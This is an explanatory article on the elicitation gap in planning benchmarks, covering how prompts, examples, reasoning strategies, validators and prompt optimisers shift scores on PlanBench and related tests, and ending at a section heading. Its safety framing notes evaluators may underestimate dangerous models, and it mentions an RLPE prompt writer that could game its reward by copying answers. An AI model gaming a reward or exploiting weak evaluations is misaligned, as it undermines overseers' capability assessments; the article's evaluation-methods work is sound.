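# How much a language model's measured planning ability depends on the prompt

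## What is an elicitation gap, and how is planning measured?

Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to get a trained language model to perform as well as it can on a test. It includes wording the prompt (the text the model receives), giving the model tools, allowing extra computation and training the model further. The elicitation gap is the best score that a stated set of these methods can reach, minus the score the evaluator measured. When the gap is large, a low score may be due more to a poor prompt than to a weak model.

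The concern comes largely from safety testing, where an evaluator who underestimates a dangerous model may clear it for release. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) credit Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which all test AI models, with documenting the gap. *Frontier Lag* argues that unless testers report how they elicited a model's capability, a claim about that capability is only a claim about one testing configuration. The paper's audit of published evaluations found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on or off.

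METR (2024) suggests that evaluators add a safety margin to a measured score to allow for abilities that later improvements could unlock. The developer might make those improvements before the next round of tests, or outsiders might make them with stolen model weights. To set the margin, an evaluator needs a rough estimate of the elicitation gap.

Planning suits this question because a program can check the answers. It needs no human judge and no model answer to compare against.

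### A planning task, solved and failed

A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of permitted actions. The model must produce a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. The standard teaching example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some coloured blocks and one hand that can hold one block at a time.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example problem. The red block is on the blue block, and the yellow block is on the orange block. The blue and orange blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the red block. The final positions of the blue and yellow blocks do not matter.

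Four actions are available. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | What must be true before | What becomes true | What stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Put down X | the hand holds X | X is on the table, X is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds X |
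| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | the hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds X, Y is clear |

The shortest valid plan has four steps: unstack yellow from orange, put down yellow, pick up orange, and stack orange on red. Yellow has to move because it is on top of orange. Red can stay on blue because the goal doesn't require it to be on the table.

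*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, a companion study by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), includes an invalid plan that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for the same instance: unstack red from blue, put down red, pick up orange, stack orange on red. The first two steps are legal. The third is not, because yellow is still on orange and the hand can only pick up a clear block. The plan fails at that step, even though its last step is the move that the goal calls for.

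A plan validator does this checking automatically. It keeps a list of the facts that currently hold. At each step, it compares the action's preconditions (the second column of the table) with that list. If they all hold, it updates the list with the action's effects; if one does not, it rejects the plan. After the last step, it checks whether the goal holds. Valmeekam and colleagues used a validator called VAL and turned its output into messages. These identify the illegal step and the unmet precondition or, if every step was legal, the unmet part of the goal.

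For this check, the program needs the task in a formal notation, and the standard one is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which dates from 1998. A PDDL domain file lists the kinds of facts that can be true or false and the actions with their preconditions and effects, much as in the table above. A separate problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal.

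The notation fixes the logic completely, so the names in it are arbitrary and a tester can replace them, which is called obfuscation. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. Conventional planning software treats the obfuscated task as identical to the original. Drew McDermott, one of PDDL's designers, brought obfuscated domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that it does.

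GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld tasks, but only 26 of the same 600 when the names in them were replaced with misleading ones, and 12 when they were replaced with random ones. Valmeekam and colleagues inferred that the model was matching patterns rather than reasoning. The results show that familiar names helped this 2023 model under one style of query, but not how well it could have done under a different one.

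### PlanBench and its official query

Valmeekam and colleagues built the PlanBench benchmark from tasks of this kind. Only two of its eight types of test ask the model for a plan to a new problem in the ordinary sense. The others cover related skills, such as spotting the flaw in a finished plan or predicting the state that a series of actions leads to. The main Blocksworld set has 600 instances, with three to five blocks each. People find them fairly easy. The companion study gave each of 50 participants one randomly chosen instance, and 39 wrote a valid plan. Of those plans, 35 were as short as possible.

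A program generates the instances in PDDL and translates them into English through fixed templates. The official query is "one-shot", meaning that it includes one solved example. It opens by describing someone who is playing with a set of blocks and wants to arrange them into stacks. It then lists the four actions, followed by eleven lines of restrictions that state the preconditions and effects in everyday language. The solved example comes next and gives a starting arrangement, a goal, and a correct plan, with one action per line between opening and closing tags. The query ends with the task itself, which stops just after the opening tag so that the model will continue from there.

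The query contains hardly any instructions. It has no advice to think step by step, track the position of the blocks or check the plan before answering, and it shows the output format only by example. A prompt writer could change any of these. In *RLPE*, a study that trains one model to write prompts for another, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) use the official query as their baseline prompt, which is the benchmark's default, left unchanged. The rules are the only part a prompt can hardly omit, since Singhal and colleagues note that the puzzles are "basically impossible to solve" without some version of them.

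The layout of a model's reply also affects its score, because software has to find the plan before checking it. The grader in Singhal and colleagues' experiments scans every line and counts a line as a step only if it contains exactly one action with fully named blocks. This includes lines of visible working, so the grader can count an action the model was only considering. A model can therefore score zero even if it finds a correct plan.

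PlanBench has two grading rules, and the same plan can pass under one and fail under the other. The plan-generation test accepts any valid plan, while the cost-optimal test accepts only a valid plan that takes the least total time. Every Blocksworld action takes one minute, so that means a plan with the fewest actions. The cost-optimal query states the action times and asks the model to minimise the total.

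GPT-4 gave the same six-step plan for the example instance under both the plan-generation query and the cost-optimal query, although four steps would have been enough. It unstacked yellow and put it down, unstacked red and put it down, then picked up orange and stacked it on red. The grader marked this plan correct under the plan-generation query. Under the cost-optimal query, GPT-4 accurately added that the plan would take six minutes, but the answer is wrong by the shortest-plan rule.

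The longer plan moves every block to the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up, a method that works on any Blocksworld task. A model that follows this method correctly can score very well when any valid plan counts, without looking for an efficient one. The plan-generation query leaves unclear whether extra moves lose marks. When Singhal and colleagues switched from accepting any valid plan to accepting only the shortest, average scores fell by 20 points or more under the prompts that two leading models had written.

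### Defining the score and the gap

Singhal and colleagues give a definition of accuracy under a prompt that serves well here. Write S(p) for the score under prompt p:

S(p) = E_q E_y [ R(q, y) ]

Here q is a task drawn at random from the kind the test covers, and y is an answer the model gives to prompt p with q inserted. R(q, y) is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The two E's are averages, one over tasks and one over the different answers the model might give to the same task. S(p) is therefore the chance that the model solves a randomly chosen task when the evaluator uses prompt p.

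In this formula, p varies while the model, the kind of task and the grading rule stay fixed. Obfuscating the tasks or switching to the shortest-plan rule creates a different test with its own S, so a drop in score between the two tests is not an elicitation gap.

Now let M be a set of elicitation methods, and let p₀ be the prompt the evaluator used. For a method that goes beyond wording, such as giving the model a tool, S(m) is the same average with the model set up in that way. Then:

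gap = (highest S(m) for any m in M) − S(p₀)

This quantity is undefined until someone specifies M. "The best the model could do" might refer to prompts alone, to prompts with tools, or to a model that has had further training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, tools such as a Python interpreter, and choosing the best of several answers. It also includes agent scaffolds (programs around the model that let it act repeatedly and refine its work) and groups of model copies that criticise one another. METR's elicitation guidelines go further and call for at least basic fine-tuning (additional training) to improve instruction following and tool use. Two evaluators who each followed a different one of these documents could therefore correctly report different gaps for the same model.

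As an invented example, suppose a model solves 30% of Blocksworld tasks under the baseline prompt and 38% under a human-written prompt that tells it to track the blocks after each move. It solves 52% under an optimised prompt, which an automatic search found by scoring many candidates on example tasks. When it can also run a plan validator and revise its answer, it solves 81%. After further training on similar tasks, it solves 90% with the same prompts and tools.

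| Methods in the set | Best score | Gap if the evaluator used the baseline prompt (30%) | Gap if the evaluator used the optimised prompt (52%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three prompts | 52% | 22 points | 0 points |
| Prompts and the validator | 81% | 51 points | 29 points |
| Prompts, the validator and further training | 90% | 60 points | 38 points |

All six gaps start from the same model. Adding a method to the set can raise the best score but never lower it, so the gap can be zero over a few prompts and large over a wider set. Including every possible prompt would not solve this, because one of them lists the answers to all 600 test tasks, and a model could score 100% by copying those answers without any planning.

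Tools also make planning ability harder to measure. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld tasks that GPT-4 had failed under the one-shot query and sent it error messages from the plan validator VAL, for up to 15 rounds per task. GPT-4 then solved 41 of them. This result is evidence of what GPT-4 could do with a validator attached, but much weaker evidence of what it could plan alone, because VAL found each error.

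### Telling the gap from noise

S(p) is an average over all tasks of a given kind, but an evaluator sees only a sample of them. If the true score is 40% and the test has 600 tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 600, or 2 percentage points. Measured scores from 36% to 44% would not be surprising. If two prompts score 40% and 43% on separate samples of that size, the evaluator has no good evidence that either is better. Using the same tasks for both prompts usually makes the comparison more precise, because a harder than average sample then lowers both scores.

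The model's own randomness adds to this. Many models choose their words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Valmeekam and colleagues set it to zero so that the model would give the same answer each time, which leaves only the chance involved in the choice of tasks. Singhal and colleagues ran their main task model at temperature 1 and reported error bars across ten different prompts by the same writer. Those bars mostly show how much scores vary between one writer's prompts, rather than how much one prompt's score would change on a second run.

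A larger sample reduces noise but doesn't change the gap, which is a difference between true averages. Noise can still look like a gap, because measuring the gap involves picking the highest score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with a true score of 40%, on separate samples of 600 tasks. The highest measured score will be close to 44% on average, so the evaluator will seem to have found a gap of nearly 4 points when there is none. The evaluator can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on a development set and then scoring it on a separate test set, because the noise that raised its first score doesn't carry over to the second.

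Variation between runs can point to a problem rather than noise. METR treats it as a warning sign when an agent scores, for example, 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated attempts at the same task marked out of ten. The task might be ambiguous, the software might be crashing, or a lucky guess might earn high marks. Or the model may be able to do the task, but the elicitation brings this out only some of the time. In that case, averaging over many more runs would give a very precise value of S(p) without making the gap any smaller.

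## How much do human-written prompts change planning scores?

People can vary how a planning prompt describes the task, which solved examples it includes and what kind of reasoning it requests. Valmeekam and colleagues varied all three in 2023, but GPT-4, the best model they tested, still produced a valid plan for only about 12% of tasks on average across their domains. Scores differed widely between prompts, and later studies of other models found that some prompts raised scores by more, while others lowered them.

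### Describing the task

The task can be written in English or in PDDL. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems in English but only 75 in PDDL. Without an example, it solved 210 in English and 106 in PDDL. The two versions describe the same problems, so the notation alone lowered GPT-4's score by 17 to 22 percentage points. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 tasks in either notation when given one example.

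Valmeekam and colleagues wrote their English descriptions by hand for each domain. Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2025) automated this work in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*. GPT-4o turns each PDDL fact and action into an English phrase, guided by the same few sample conversions for every domain. Fixed rules then join the phrases into a full description that preserves the logic. The researchers compared automatic and manual descriptions on 60 tasks from three domains and found that neither kind was clearly better. When GPT-4o had to write a whole plan, it solved about 18 tasks with the automatic descriptions and 21 with the manual ones. When it also had to write out its reasoning between actions, it solved 30 with the automatic descriptions and 25 with the manual ones.

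Stein and colleagues also report that their English prompts outperform raw PDDL, but this depends on what the model has to do. On 260 tasks from 13 domains, GPT-4o wrote slightly more valid plans from PDDL (106) than from English (100). A crude template translation, with phrases such as "are in relation 'on'", produced the fewest (75). When the model chose one action at a time and a simulator reported the result, it solved more tasks with English (174) than with PDDL (156). PDDL had greatly lowered GPT-4's score on Blocksworld, but GPT-4o solved 13 of 20 Blocksworld tasks in either notation, so PDDL does not always reduce performance there.

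Newer evidence comes from Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, whose current results use plans generated between June and September 2026. They ran four types of PlanBench prompt on eight models, with 100 tasks in each of five problem sets. Four of the models are small ones with public weights, from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. These are their success rates on Blocksworld tasks with three blocks:

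| Model | English, no example | English, one example | English, tracking the state | PDDL, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 27% | 14% | 5% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 15% | 8% | 0% |

No prompt type is best for all four models, but the percentages are hard to compare because Armony and colleagues discarded every answer from which they could not extract a plan. This removed 5,479 of the 16,000 expected plans across the study. For example, the published averages for Qwen3 14B under PDDL are consistent with three valid plans out of 11 extracted. The score would then be 3% if it counted all 100 tasks, instead of 27%.

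Across all eight models and five problem sets, the average success rate was 58% with PDDL and 23% with the one-example English prompt. This is weak evidence that PDDL helps, because some of the English scores may come from a fault in the test. On the larger Blocksworld set, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 0% with the one-example English prompt, but at least 90% with PDDL and with the English state-tracking prompt. Their other plan-quality scores with the one-example prompt also match to two decimal places. Three different models are unlikely to fail identically, so a faulty prompt or plan-reading program is a more plausible explanation.

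Wording can change scores within English too. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, generated 2,296 easy workflow tasks, in which a model must put software tools in the right order and ask the user for missing information. The shortest plan for each task had at most eight steps. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave valid answers 77% of the time with a verbose prompt and 60% with a concise one. On the tasks that had a solution, however, the larger Llama-3.1-405B did best, scoring 85% with the concise prompt. Kang attributes the 70B model's higher overall score largely to its ability to recognise tasks with no solution. The verbose prompt may therefore have changed how readily the model declared a task impossible, as well as how well it planned.

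### Choosing the examples

A solved example in the prompt did not help GPT-4 on Blocksworld tasks written in English, but the model solved 28 of 200 Logistics tasks with an example and 15 without. The older GPT-3.5 solved 37 of 600 Blocksworld tasks with an example and 8 without. An example shows the answer format as well as a method, so some of the improvement may come from the model writing more plans that the grading software could read.

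The choice of example could matter as well. Valmeekam and colleagues took the tasks that an earlier model, Instruct-GPT3, had solved and replaced the example plan in the prompt with another. Accuracy fell, which they interpreted as a sign of pattern matching. But accuracy on tasks a model has solved can only stay the same or fall, so almost any change to the prompt might have produced a drop. A fairer test would also rerun the tasks the model had failed, to see how many it now solved.

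Adding more solved examples to the prompt improves planning accuracy, but only up to a limit that varies by domain. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64 solved tasks in PDDL. On Blocksworld, accuracy began to level off at about eight examples and peaked at around 16. On Logistics, it stopped improving after two. A benchmark that gives only one example may therefore give too few for Blocksworld but nearly enough for Logistics.

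### Asking for a reasoning strategy

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before or while it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a detailed form of it on GPT-4. They annotated each action in the solved example with the states before and after it and the reason it was legal, and they told the model to do the same. Its Blocksworld score rose only from 206 to 214 of 600, but its score on the version with misleading names more than doubled, from 26 to 54. Two of these researchers and a colleague later found that chain-of-thought gains on Blocksworld depend on prompts written for a narrow class of problems.

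*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) reports a broader comparison. Its test has ten tasks in each of five domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and two new domains about assigning web traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. Forty tasks have a solution, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 actions, and ten have none. GPT-5 wrote English descriptions of the tasks from the PDDL files, and the researchers checked them. The models received these descriptions without solved examples and had to return either a plan, which a validator checked, or a statement that the task was unsolvable.

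The researchers compared six prompting strategies:

- **Direct prompting** asks for the plan at once.
- **Chain-of-thought** lets the model reason freely after "Let's think step by step", and then asks for the plan.
- **Plan-and-Solve** first asks for an outline of 4 to 10 subgoals.
- **Step-Back** first asks for 6 to 12 general constraints.
- **Self-Refine** has the model criticise and redraft its plan for up to three rounds.
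- **Tree of Thoughts** has the model propose several continuations of a partial plan, score them and keep the best two. It does this six times and then completes the plan.

Each model attempted each task once per strategy. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved, so one task is worth 2.5 percentage points. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

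| Strategy | Tokens used, compared with direct | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1× | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | about 3× | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | about 2× | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Step-Back | about 2× | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Self-Refine | about 5× | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
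| Tree of Thoughts | about 22× | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |

Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score by 20 points, but Flash-Lite solved one fewer task with it than with direct prompting. No other strategy helped Flash-Lite either. The two strategies that used the most tokens, 5 and 22 times as many as direct prompting, brought no clear gain, and Tree of Thoughts lowered the scores of three models. Under every strategy, most failed plans contained an illegal action (89% overall). The models identified a task as unsolvable in only 22 of 240 attempts, and 13 of those were on a single task in which the robot could never pick up a ball.

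The four models' average scores across the strategies ranged from 17% to 61%, while the strategies' average scores across the models ranged from 28% to 48%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that planning success varied more with the model than with the prompt. However, this comparison depends on which models and prompts are included, and the researchers chose a weaker and a stronger model from each company, which widens the range between models.

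Extra tools can lower a model's measured score. In another test, the same models acted one step at a time and had tools for inspecting the current state. Every model did worse this way, and GPT-4o's best score was 40%. An illegal action ended the attempt, yet the models checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. The setting was no harder in principle, because the models could have written a full plan first and then carried it out.

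The gains in the table may not carry over to current models. All four models tested are old, and the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from mid-2024. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length before answering, because such models already do part of what these strategies ask for.

### Why a 20-point gain did not survive correction

None of the gains in the table were statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT-4o's 20-point gain fell short because only 10 of the 40 tasks had different results under the two prompts. With chain-of-thought, the model solved nine tasks that it had failed under direct prompting, and it failed one that it had solved.

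The researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks whose result changed. If the prompt made no difference, each of those ten changes would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.021

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so this gain would be significant if it were the only comparison. But the study compared five strategies with direct prompting on four models, which makes 20 comparisons. If no strategy had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

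The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive across all 20 comparisons to at most 5%. It tests the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, the next below 0.05 / 19, and so on. At the first failure, that comparison and all the remaining ones count as not significant. Here the smallest p-value was 0.021, so no comparison was significant after correction. Two other gains had also been significant before correction, chain-of-thought for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.03) and Plan-and-Solve for Flash (p = 0.04).

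With 40 tasks and 20 comparisons, no 20-point gain could have passed the significance test. Twenty points are eight tasks, and even eight gained with none lost gives a p of 2 / 2⁸, or 0.0078. Nine gained and none lost gives 0.0039, which is still too high. Ten gained and none lost would pass, with a p of 0.00195, but that is a 25-point gain. With 80 tasks and the same pattern of results, 18 gained and two lost, the 20-point gain would have passed, with a p of about 0.0004.

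Chain-of-thought may still help. It raised the scores of three of the four models by 15 to 20 points, and the 20 separate tests do not account for that consistency. An evaluator who had planned in advance to test only chain-of-thought on GPT-4o could have reported the gain without correcting for multiple tests.

### Telling the model how to check its plan

Self-Refine achieved little in that study, but the researchers had limited its critic to mechanical faults, such as unknown names and bad formatting. Bohnet and colleagues instead had the model check the logic of its own plan, without help from a validator. Their critique prompt repeats the domain's rules. For each action, it tells the model to look up the preconditions, check whether they hold and write out the resulting state. If the model labels the plan wrong, it tries again with the rejected plan and the critique in its context, for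 up to ten rounds.

On the 600 PlanBench Blocksworld tasks, the critique prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8% to 85.5%. A majority vote among five critiques raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached when a validator supplied the verdicts. With a simpler version of the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

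The exact instructions accounted for most of the difference in scores. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critique prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks. About 56% of Gemini's first plans were correct with every version.

| Critique prompt | Accuracy after the final round |
|---|---|
| Full version | 79.5% |
| Without the domain's rules | 74.4% |
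| Also without the three-step checking procedure | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% |

The last version still asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, but it gained only about one point. An evaluator who tried only that wording might have concluded that self-critique does not work. As a critic, the model mainly erred by approving faulty plans, which ends the process early. The full version used about six model calls per task, the last version about three, and the baseline one. The gain therefore comes from both better instructions and extra computation, and these figures do not separate their effects.

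Detailed instructions can help more recent models too. Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, tested three strategies on 189 liquid-mixing tasks, in which a model must work out how much to pour from one vessel into another. They turned off the models' built-in reasoning modes to avoid interference with the prompts. Their own prompt tells the model to find the gap between the current state and the goal, calculate the pour that would close it and list the contents of every vessel after each step.

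This prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 77.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought to 94.5%, but GPT-5.4's only from 74.3% to 78.5%. It used roughly two to four times as many tokens as chain-of-thought. When Li and Kingsford gave Claude three chain-of-thought attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked, it reached 86.8%, so extra attempts alone would not explain its gain. Another strategy, which has the model search through possible actions and periodically record the state, raised Claude's score to 85.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 25.7% to 19.8%.

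### How large the effects are, and how certain

The table below compares some of these changes with the variation expected by chance. The last column gives a rough standard error for each change, calculated from the two scores and the number of tasks as if the scores came from separate samples. A change of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. For a set of 20 comparisons, that threshold should be about three standard errors.

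| Model and change of prompt | Tasks | Change in score (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PDDL to English | 600 | +21.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4, plain example to state-tracking example | 600 | +1.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, direct to chain-of-thought | 40 | +20.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, concise to verbose | 2,296 | +17.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no critique to critique with voting | 600 | +39.5 | 2.4 |
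| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain-of-thought to means-ends prompt | 189 | +16.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4, chain-of-thought to means-ends prompt | 189 | +4.2 | 4.4 |

Human-written prompts can change a planning score by about 15 to 40 points, and several of these changes are far too large to be sampling noise. The table includes some of the largest effects in each study, so these changes are not typical. The same change of prompt often has a much smaller effect on another model and sometimes lowers its score, so an evaluator cannot add a gain measured on one model to another model's score.

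More studies report large effects than support them with formal statistics. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested 20 differences in success and could confirm none. Bohnet and colleagues reported confidence intervals, and those for their main result are far apart. Kang ran significance tests on how prompt style affected the length of plans, but not on how it affected their success.

Kang's 2,296 tasks leave little doubt that Llama-3.3-70B did better with the verbose prompt than with the concise one on that kind of task. But however small the standard error, comparing one prompt of each kind cannot show that longer prompts are better in general. That would take several verbose and several concise prompts, ideally by different writers.

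## How far do automatically optimised prompts raise planning scores?

A prompt optimiser writes candidate prompts, tries them on example tasks and keeps those that work. In the main experiment on planning, two optimisers raised a small model's Blocksworld score from about 5% to about 51%. When a stronger model instead read ten of the small model's attempts and wrote a prompt without any search, the score rose from the same 5% to 58% on average. Few of the human-written prompts in the previous section changed a score by as much. But the 5% comes from PlanBench's official query, which nobody had adjusted to the model, so the experiment doesn't show that optimisers write better planning prompts than skilled people do.

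### Sampling prompts and keeping the best

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) introduced an early optimiser called APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). A language model writes candidate instructions, and APE scores each one on example tasks and keeps the best. With InstructGPT as the task model, APE's instructions equalled or beat human-written ones on all 24 language tasks, which were short tasks such as finding rhymes. The average score, leaving out the top and bottom quarters, was 0.810 with APE's instructions and 0.749 with human-written ones.

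APE's basic method doesn't learn from the candidates it rejects. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), gives the prompt-writing model its earlier prompts with their scores, a task description and a few examples. The model proposes new prompts, OPRO scores them and adds them to the list, and the cycle repeats. New prompts can then build on what the better ones have in common.

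Both methods give the writer only each prompt's overall score. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such optimisers from those that also read individual failures. The difference matters for planning because a total score of 40%, unlike the failed answers themselves, doesn't show whether the task model tried to pick up covered blocks, stopped before reaching the goal or laid out its plans in a way the grader couldn't read.

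### Learning from failures

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, built an optimiser around written criticism. They call the criticism a "gradient", by analogy with the numbers that tell a neural network in training how to adjust its weights. One update goes as follows:

1. The task model answers a question under the current prompt.
2. A language model evaluates the answer and writes criticism of it.
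3. The language model reads the prompt, the answer and the criticism, and explains how the prompt should change.
4. It rewrites the prompt to take account of that explanation.

TextGrad can also process several questions at once and combine the comments before rewriting the prompt. In one example, the task model's starting prompt was to think step by step and answer in a set format. The final prompt was to list each item with its quantity, add up the list, check that each item was relevant and double-check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The new advice suits little besides counting questions, so the gain is weak evidence of how the prompt would do on other tasks.

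*PromptAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) arranges the same kind of revision as a tree. Each node is a version of the prompt, and each branch is the feedback on the task model's errors that led to the next version. The search favours branches that have scored well on held-out examples but also returns to branches it has rarely tried. If a revision doesn't lead to better prompts, the search can go back to an earlier prompt and try different feedback.

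### How GEPA searches

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) also revises prompts by reading failures, but it keeps a varied pool of them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that starts from a simple prompt and a set of training tasks:

1. GEPA divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on every selection task.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the task model on a small batch of feedback tasks. It records the model's reasoning, answers and scores, and any written feedback from the grader.
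3. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out which instructions caused the successes and failures, and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same small batch and discards it if the score has not improved.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on every selection task.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

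The written feedback in step 2 could be a compiler's error message or, for a plan, a validator's note about an illegal step. Partial credit also gives an optimiser more information than pass or fail. For trip planning, *Object Aligner* (2026) compares an itinerary with the correct one stay by stay, so an itinerary with the right stays in the wrong order loses marks.

The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA picks a prompt in step 2. Here is an invented example with three prompts and four selection tasks, where 1 means solved:

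| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

GEPA finds the best score on each task. It drops B, because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. C has the lowest average, but GEPA keeps it because only C solves task 4. GEPA then picks a prompt to revise at random, weighted by the number of tasks on which each has the top score, so it picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. It can therefore build a better prompt from whatever instruction let C solve task 4, whereas an optimiser that always revised the prompt with the highest average would choose A every time.

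Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule for choosing which prompts to revise with two alternatives on four benchmarks, with Qwen3 8B as the task model. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) traces a short GEPA run on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the task model. The one-line starting prompt scored 85.9 on the selection tasks, on a scale that also gives credit for correct formatting. The first revision, with instructions to output only a boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, scored 86.8. The second added a format for multiple-choice answers and some reminders about the subject matter, and scored 91.9. GEPA discarded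 the next two revisions after the small-batch test. It kept another in the pool, which scored 91.2, but the second revision remained the best. On 250 separate test problems, the second revision raised the share of correct answers from 85.2% to 90.8%.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, none of them about planning. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while TextGrad raised it to 59.1%. GEPA's gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 5 to 31 points.

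The smaller gains are uncertain. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) scored GEPA's published prompts five times each with the same task model. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, GEPA beat the starting prompt by 2.4 points, about half the 4.9 that Agrawal and colleagues had reported.

### How RLPE trains a prompt writer

GEPA and TextGrad both depend on the model that writes the revisions, but neither trains that model to write better ones. RLPE (Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering) does train it. Singhal and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy for each benchmark.

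The writer sees ten traces. A trace shows a question, the task model's reasoning and final reply, the grader's verdict and a correct answer. The writer then produces one prompt for the whole benchmark. To score that prompt, the task model attempts the same ten questions again with it. The reward is:

Acc_T(p) = (1 / |T|) × Σ E_y [ R(q, y) ], summed over the questions q in T

T is the batch of traces (|T| = 10), and the other symbols mean the same as in the definition of S(p). The reward is the share of the ten questions that the task model now gets right, so six correct answers give a reward of 0.6. If the writer breaks the required format, for example by leaving out the placeholder for the question, the reward is −0.1 and the task model does not run.

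The writer produces eight prompts for each batch of traces. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares their rewards and adjusts the writer's weights to make prompts like the better ones more likely. A full training run covers 12,800 prompts and takes 9 to 14 hours on five high-end chips. The trained writer can then produce a new prompt from ten traces in one call.

The writer has just seen the correct answers to the ten questions used to compute the reward, so it could get a high reward by copying those answers into the prompt. Singhal and colleagues score the finished prompts on a separate test set, where the copied answers would not help.

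They also removed training questions that gave the writer little to learn from. They ran a few strong and a few weak prompts on the data and kept a question only if the task model solved it more often with the strong ones. This removed questions that the model always solved or always failed. They did not filter the test set, so the scores below include tasks on which the prompt makes no difference.

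### Scores on PlanBench's shortest-plan task

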